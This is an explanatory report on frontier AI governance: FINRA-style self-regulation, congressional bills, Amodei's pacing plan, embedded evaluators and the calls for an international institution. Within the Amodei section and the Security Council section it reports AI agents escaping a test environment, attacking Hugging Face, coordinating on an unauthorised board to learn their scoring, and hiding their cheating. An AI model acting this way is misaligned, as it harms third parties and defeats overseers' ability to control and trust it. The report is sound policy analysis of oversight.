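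Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. A developer can calculate that figure before training ends, while benchmark scores are available only afterwards. Thomas concedes that computation measures the scale of training, not what the model can do, so he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. He would have a federal agency decide any changes to the threshold, because the body's members would have an interest in where it was set.

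### Money and seats

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, and wants enough to hire leading researchers and run large tests. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Two hundred of them would cost $200 million a year, nearly twice INPO's budget, before the body spends anything on computing time. Industry funding has the advantage that members' dues do not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. The IAEA's trouble with late payers suggests that this advantage is important.

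Thomas prefers a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Users of foreign and open models on American servers would also contribute, and no developer would provide so much of the budget that it could threaten to withhold its share.

The essay calls for a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In his interview with Axios, Hassabis added that independent members should be a majority, and suggested winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Thomas thinks the members don't need to be that eminent, because staff would write the tests. The board would approve rules and settle disputes, which takes judgement and some experience of confronting companies. Under Thomas's proposal, a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members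 and the existing independent members. That would make it hard to pack the board with allies, but it would also let the industry members block a candidate they consider too strict.

### Foreign and open models

The rules would apply to every frontier-class model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin. A condition on US deployment works well against a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. But the developer of an open model, which publishes the files for anyone to download and run, may be abroad and may have no American customers to lose. It also can't recall the files once people have copied them.

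Thomas would therefore put the duty on the American companies that host or use such models. Cloud providers could offer a closed foreign model only if its US version had passed. The supervising federal agency would keep a register of open models it had tested at public expense. A company could use a registered model if it declared, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

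A determined person could still download an unregistered model. Thomas accepts this because businesses account for most use and, he thinks, much of the risk. He may be right about accidents, but the register is unlikely to stop a criminal group from using an unregistered model to plan an attack.

He would not give foreign developers a vote on the rules. Their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and he doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company help test an American model's hacking ability.

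### The power to slow everyone down

Hassabis mentions a slowdown only briefly, saying that if the situation became serious enough, the body's role could grow to include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He does not say who would make that decision, what evidence they would need, how long the slowdown would last or whether a lab that is behind would have to slow down as much as the leader.

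Hassabis also does not specify what developers would slow down. They could delay releases, stop training larger models or limit the computing power they use for research. With the powers his essay proposes, the body could check only whether releases were delayed, because it would see a model no more than 30 days before release. It could not distinguish a developer that kept training in private from one that had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, pacing is hardest to sustain in this situation.

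The penalty has a similar gap. Once review was compulsory, the body could keep a new model off the US market, but the developer could still use it for its own research throughout the slowdown and come out with a larger lead. In the two-developer example, coordination without a penalty is enough only if the prize for racing alone is low. Thomas would close part of the gap by testing models that developers use only internally and auditing how they train them.

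Thomas also wants Congress to exempt coordination on safety from antitrust law. He suggests that until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims.

### From an American body to international standards

Hassabis argues that the United States is well placed to take the first step, given its economic and technical standing, and hopes that its example will lead other countries to a consensus on the most serious risks. He does not propose a treaty or a timetable.

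Access to the American market could help extend the American tests to foreign developers, since any developer that wanted American customers would have to pass them, whatever its own government required. Foreign airlines similarly depend on the Federal Aviation Administration's view of their regulators. Google's policy paper, as Thomas describes it, proposes a further stage in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. This would spare developers several reviews of the same model, but the United States and China would each have to rely on tests that its main rival had run on that rival's companies.

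Market access does much less to spread a slowdown across developers. Like outsider C in the first section's example, a Chinese developer that sells mostly at home could keep training while American developers waited.

### Five unresolved questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy discussed several of these gaps in an article that the Council on Foreign Relations published on 23 July. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was formerly the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think a FINRA-style body is a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but that its success depends on five issues the proposals leave open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

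On independence, they compare developers that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and investors rely on its grade when deciding whether to buy. But the company or bank selling the bond usually pays the agency's fee. The seller can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, so a strict agency loses business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many securities that were built on risky mortgages and later collapsed in value.

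The comparison fits less well if every frontier developer has to join a single body, because developers cannot switch to a more lenient one. FINRA, for example, fines the firms that fund it. The comparison fits better while participation is voluntary, since a developer that receives a harsh report can withhold its next model from review. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would have developers commit funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

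A reviewer that could open every developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, a national security problem that FINRA has never had because brokers' accounts contain no military secrets. The body could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies, without their protections, if they were too involved, but dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them if the agencies were involved too little. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

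Hassabis's international hopes depend most on whether governments and the public see the body as legitimate. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust a body that tests for bioweapons but ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

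Their fourth question is about access and talent. Developers currently let outsiders test their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and they employ most of the people who have the skills to do the testing. The article recommends stable careers for evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules so that a job at the body is not just a step towards a job at a company it reviews.

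Measurement may be the most damaging of the five to Hassabis's scheme. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a test result applies only to one version of a model on one date, while developers keep changing their models after release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would describe early test results as provisional. A 30-day review that ends in a pass is the kind of one-time assessment they warn against.

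The article's main structural proposal is to split the work three ways. One institution would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, so that different evaluators could compare results. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, and the article suggests pairing the national-security expertise of the research institute RAND with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

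Under this arrangement, a company that paid for testing equipment would gain little say over the pass mark. But someone else would have to fund the standard-setting, and the article names no donor. Three institutions would also need to work together quickly if a developer were waiting to release a model.

### The White House draft

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The plan would have given a larger role in setting safety standards to AI companies and to Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX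 and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all praised Hassabis's proposals.

Thomas doubted that the SEC was the right supervisor. It has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the expertise and clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models.

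Morgan (2026) objected in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is itself unconstitutional. Courts have so far disagreed, largely because the SEC can overrule FINRA. An AI body with compulsory rules would therefore need a federal supervisor with similar powers, and Thomas thinks only Congress can create the full arrangement.

Administration officials first circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August the draft had reportedly made no further progress, as Hess (2026) noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

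Accounts of the reason differ. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted the body's appointees to share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan altogether. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports more generally that the draft lacked support within the administration.

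In early September, officials were still weighing two industry-run options, a FINRA-style body and voluntary ratings like those of the American film industry, according to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

李 reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the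 Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It had apparently not launched by early December 2026.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members thought it had too few resources.

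The group discussed prominent candidates to run or advise the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, head of the testing organisation METR. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. A well-known chief executive might help protect the authority from its founders, but the rules for dismissing that person would matter more.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers that avoid review would eventually lose access to the US market, a penalty only the government can impose. The developers' version has no such penalty, and its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. The authority would need a substitute for FINRA's compulsory membership or INPO's link to insurance. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to developers that follow standards approved by CAISI, and large customers or insurers might make similar demands.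 Private standards would also be less vulnerable to Morgan's constitutional objection, as long as they lacked the force of law.

The authority may also leave out some of its founders' competitors. It would write the benchmarks that decide which models need review, and Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round. Without Meta, the founders would learn more about one another's conduct but nothing new about Meta's. 李 also reports the doubts of someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group the same three companies had earlier founded with Microsoft. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

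A separate agreement with the White House covers more companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord that has no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December they agreed to deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor its models' safety. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

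The accord includes two companies whose leaders had resisted a regulator, but each company picks its own auditor. That makes the accord much closer to the credit-rating arrangement than Hassabis's single body would be. A shared authority that certified auditors could at least exclude the most lenient ones.

### Objections to self-regulation

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised AI companies policing themselves at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant had little effect until the federal regulator shut the plant down, which supports their view.

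The developers do not seem to have answered Gates or Clegg directly, but they had already asked for more than self-regulation. They first wanted federal oversight and turned to a private body when the executive order stalled. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei have each published a plan for outside testing before release and a single body that could restrict access to models, though they differ over how much power the federal government should have. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed national and international standards.

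This is a fair defence of the companies' sincerity, and private standards can prepare the way for public ones, as American brokers' own rules did. But developers that write the first rules may shape what the law later requires. Thomas expects early participants to have an advantage in setting lasting norms. A private body could also make legislation seem less urgent, although Congress had three serious proposals before it by December.

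### The bills before Congress

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before developers used them, even internally, and developers would be liable if their models took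 unintended actions that harmed others.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing frontier models. This would add much of what Hassabis's proposal leaves out, because a named agency would order the slowdown, the limits would cover development as well as release, and on-site evaluators might notice a breach. The limits would still be hard to enforce on developers training models abroad.

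The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and none has become law. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the act in December 2026, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, several months after the date by which Hassabis warned that open models could pose grave biological and nuclear threats.

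## Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic without waiting for a law, and called on the whole industry to slow down. The title echoes the employees' July statement, which Fist and Khan say more than 1,300 people have signed.

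Amodei says two developments convinced him. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026.

The other was a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents and hundreds of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared board for months and noticed only after the attack.

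The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

Amodei says he opposed a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their risks was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He wants a slowdown now because researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend the time on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm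 that they had.

### From one company to all governments

Amodei's plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on taking them in order. Anthropic began with the step it could take alone, giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

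He then wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US law to support the plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's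 best safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

A complete stop would be easier to check than a limit on how fast capabilities improve. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is a temporary ban on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to make companies use all their computing power to run finished models. Inspectors would then have to distinguish running a model from training one, but would not need to measure how fast capabilities were growing. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

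### The lead as a limit on slowing down

Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much time as American companies are ahead of their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead, which he regards as a significant risk to national security.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of the leading Chinese project, which continues at the same speed. A four-month pause would cut the American lead to two months, and an eight-month pause would put American developers two months behind.

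Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping. At half speed, American developers lose half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead lasts a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. Either way, American AI reaches any level of capability at most six months later than it would have at full speed.

This limit conflicts with Amodei's hope of gaining an extra year or two, because a six-month lead can't provide that much time. Democracies would need a lead of at least a year, or China would have to slow down as well. The plan therefore depends heavily on cooperation with China, which is the part he is least sure is possible.

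The limit also rests on a judgement about which danger is worse. An eight-month stop might still be worthwhile if rushing were more dangerous than letting China get two months ahead. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him arguing that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

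Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his case without demonstrating it. A better model does not directly supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers that drones also require. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei lists loss of control among the dangers of a Chinese project and says military domination could follow if China kept control.

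### How large the lead is

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind American ones. Anthropic wrote in May that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The estimates are compatible, but neither is precise enough to plan a pause. Chan's description would fit a lead of three months or nine. A four-month pause would put China ahead if the lead were three months, but a nine-month lead would allow a pause of eight months.

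Better figures are hard to get because, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, neither government has a reason to reveal its progress or difficulties, and the companies don't either. Outsiders often learn the true position only when a new model reveals it, as in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and the gap turned out to be far narrower than it had seemed. A government that planned to use its whole lead could therefore find halfway through the slowdown that the lead was already gone. Planning around the lowest plausible estimate would be safer, but it would allow an even shorter slowdown.

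The size of the lead also depends on what one measures. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Amodei's military argument depends on whether one side could do something that the other could not detect or repair, such as disabling the other's weapons by hacking, and benchmark scores do not measure this.

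### Whether a Chinese project would keep its speed

The simple calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But in Gan's example, the follower learns from the leader, so it needs 12 months instead of six to catch up once the leader stops.

The table below measures the lead in months of progress at the pre-stop speed. The last column is based on Gan's figure that 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and on the assumption that this flow of knowledge shrinks in proportion to the gap, which reproduces his 12 months.

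| American developers stop for | If the Chinese project keeps its speed | If it slows as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | US ahead by 2 months | US ahead by 2.9 months |
| 8 months | China ahead by 2 months | US ahead by 1.1 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 6 months | About level |

On these assumptions, a six-month lead could allow a pause of almost a year, the low end of what Amodei wants, but the lead would be gone by the end. The 81% is illustrative, not a measurement of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. The result also depends on which activities stop. If American companies stopped training but kept releasing models they had already built, Chinese developers could continue learning from them for a while. A rule that delayed releases but didn't restrict internal research would reduce what Chinese developers could learn while American companies kept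 advancing.

Chip controls could also extend the time available. A Chinese project would need eight months to make up a six-month gap if the controls slowed it by a quarter, and less than five if looser controls let it go a quarter faster. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China, and according to Mowshowitz he asks Congress to pass three bills on chips.

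Export controls have slowed Chinese developers, but how much is hard to tell. Chan attributes their shortage of computing power both to the controls and to limited capital, especially at start-ups. Anthropic itself says that a substantial American lead in computing power has produced only a small lead in models. Tighter controls might therefore gain less time than their supporters expect.

### Building a lead in order to spend it

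If developers can slow down only by as much as their lead, a careful developer has a reason to race first and build a bigger one. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended keeping open the option of a plan in which responsible companies advance as fast as they can, then use their lead to make the technology safe before competitors catch up. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who see themselves as the good side speed up a technology they consider dangerous. The plan also cannot work for everyone, since two developers racing to get ahead of each other may end up with more advanced AI and no lead.

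Amodei says Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible so that rivals copy them. He rejects the description of the company as trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that setting an example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a similar argument. Liu expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year, but he keeps working because other companies' models would improve even if he slowed DeepSeek down. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI cheaply to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. An American promise to slow down only as far as the lead allows is unlikely to reassure him, because it also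 commits the US to staying ahead.

A larger American lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This risk is a reason to doubt that the United States can safely gain time just by holding China back.

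### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis committed to

The heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. According to Berkowitz, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

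Altman went further in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", and said OpenAI "will do the same". In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026.

None of the three posts gave a rate of progress, a date or the name of a model that the company would hold back. This is consistent with OpenAI's argument in June that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman had accepted a measure that a company can take by itself and left the speed of development to others. The former Trump official David Sacks and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused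 Amodei of seeking an advantage for his own company.

### What developers did next

Zhang notes that DeepSeek had released a new model, V4.1-Flash, by the day after the essay appeared. DeepSeek had made no promise to slow down. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. By November it had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis assessed in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

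A company could release a new model without breaking its word, because Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast". But the companies had not agreed on a speed, so outsiders could not tell whether a release had been paced.

Anthropic has made the most specific commitments. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time between one model and the next, while a 90-day wait would cover almost all of it.

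The six-week delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, but Anthropic mainly loses ground to OpenAI and Google. They can keep training, so the delay does not bring China six weeks closer to the American frontier. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

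A legal waiting period for all American developers would keep any one of them from falling behind the others by slowing down, but it would put them all at a disadvantage to foreign developers. Gan found that a similar rule, a required lag for research models, lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's. That would be a reason to adopt Amodei's speed limit together with an agreement with China rather than before one.

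### Evaluators inside the companies

Admitting evaluators burdens a developer much less than slowing down does. In November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that copying two non-profits' safety-testing work would cost about $25 million, or a thousandth of a $25 billion training budget. People at AI companies suggested that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. Even if the full 1% were delay, it would add less than four days to a year-long project. This may help explain why the companies agreed on evaluators before they agreed on a speed.

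In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

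Review by an outsider who can question staff and look at training is an improvement on companies' reports about themselves, because the outsider may notice something that the company left out. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

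Redactions and delays matter more when rivals need the information to decide whether to keep waiting. If a report on a six-week pause came out two months late, the pause would be over. A redaction meant to protect a trade secret could also hide how fast a model was improving, which rivals would need to know under a speed limit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, Karpf (2026) argues that the comparison with banks fails because bank examiners have the government behind them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply to work there. If the evaluators earn as much as the company's staff, he thinks the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says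 that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an unwelcome finding, which partly answers this objection. The worry about staffing is harder to dismiss, because INPO sends 18 to 25 people to inspect a single power station, while METR has six for the whole of Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators can see whether a company is still training a stronger model while it claims to be holding back, which Hassabis's 30-day review cannot do. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which brings it close to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. But it has a separate agreement with each company, and neither agreement requires one company to stop because of what METR finds at the other.

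The evaluators therefore do only part of a review body's work. They can report on conduct, but they cannot decide how much developers must slow down, order a developer to stop training or penalise one that continues. In the two-developer example, reliable reports are enough if racing alone is worth 3 to each company, but not if it is worth 5. Amodei wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would give them the legal backing that Karpf finds missing, but an American law could not place them inside DeepSeek.

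## Governments' calls for an international body, and the refusals

Only an agreement between governments could place the same reviewer in both Anthropic and DeepSeek. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal that raises the idea of an international institution for frontier AI. Støre had given his reason the week before, arguing that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

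The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was signed by Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and 21 people from 20 countries, two of them from Finland. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the number of countries as 20. A day later, when the appeal was still open to others, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were among those that signed. The United States and China did not sign, and at that stage neither had Britain, France, Japan or India.

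### What the leaders asked for

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. A company can test its own models but can't require its rivals to test theirs, so this request depends on governments passing laws, which the signatories didn't promise to do.

They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, they asked UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

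Standards would have to come first, because nobody can check compliance without them. If two countries test differently for the same danger, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, a pass in one may mean little in the other. An international institution could settle on one method, but it would have to work much faster than FINRA did on its best-execution rule, or its tests could be obsolete before it approved them.

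The phrase "enable verification" is weaker than Stanciuc's summary, in which the new body would "verify compliance", which suggests it would have its own inspectors. "Enable verification" could mean only that the institution approves test methods and trains national inspectors, while each country checks its own developers, much as Trager and colleagues proposed.

The power to convene states is the closest the call comes to pacing. If a developer found that its new model could break into a well-defended electricity company without help, and this crossed a threshold, the institution would call the states together. The leaders don't say whether the states could then order a halt or only exchange views. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause has a similar trigger, but under that proposal developers agree beforehand to stop. The institution would also have to find out about the result. If the model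 had not left the developer, only the developer, its evaluators or its government could report it.

The leaders also did not say who would set the thresholds, who would pay, or whether inspectors could examine training or only finished models. They named no sanction for a company or country that refused to cooperate.

Vague wording makes an appeal easier to sign, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a similarly vague appeal. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature seven years later, after the United States and the Soviet Union both decided they wanted one. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed the AI call.

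### The Security Council session

Two days after the call, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of three AI companies. France had convened the session as that month's president. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must now regulate AI as it had the atom.

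*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that had escaped containment, attacked other systems and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that AI companies admit their products could be catastrophic but have no convincing technical solution. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He called for governments to license frontier AI.

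Altman partly agreed. He told the Council that OpenAI did not consider itself in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before and would again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each release safe. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models since their calls to pace the frontier.

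Bengio is right that nothing forces a developer to race, but holding back alone hurts it more the longer the delay lasts. A company that can wait six weeks may not be able to wait a year, so Altman's assurance and the companies' request for common rules can both be sincere. Bengio's argument does mean that a developer can't use the lack of a new institution as an excuse for not delaying a particular model it thinks is dangerous.

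Both company heads wanted governments to take some of the decisions. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. These are milder than the authority with inspectors that he and his co-founders proposed in 2023. He reminded the Council that rival countries have sometimes cooperated when faced with a powerful new technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

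Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video link. OpenAI's escaped agents targeted his platform in July, and in its timeline of the break-in the company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in how any new body treats open models, because it hosts them for other developers.

Britain supported global rules. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that the company heads had said the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right".

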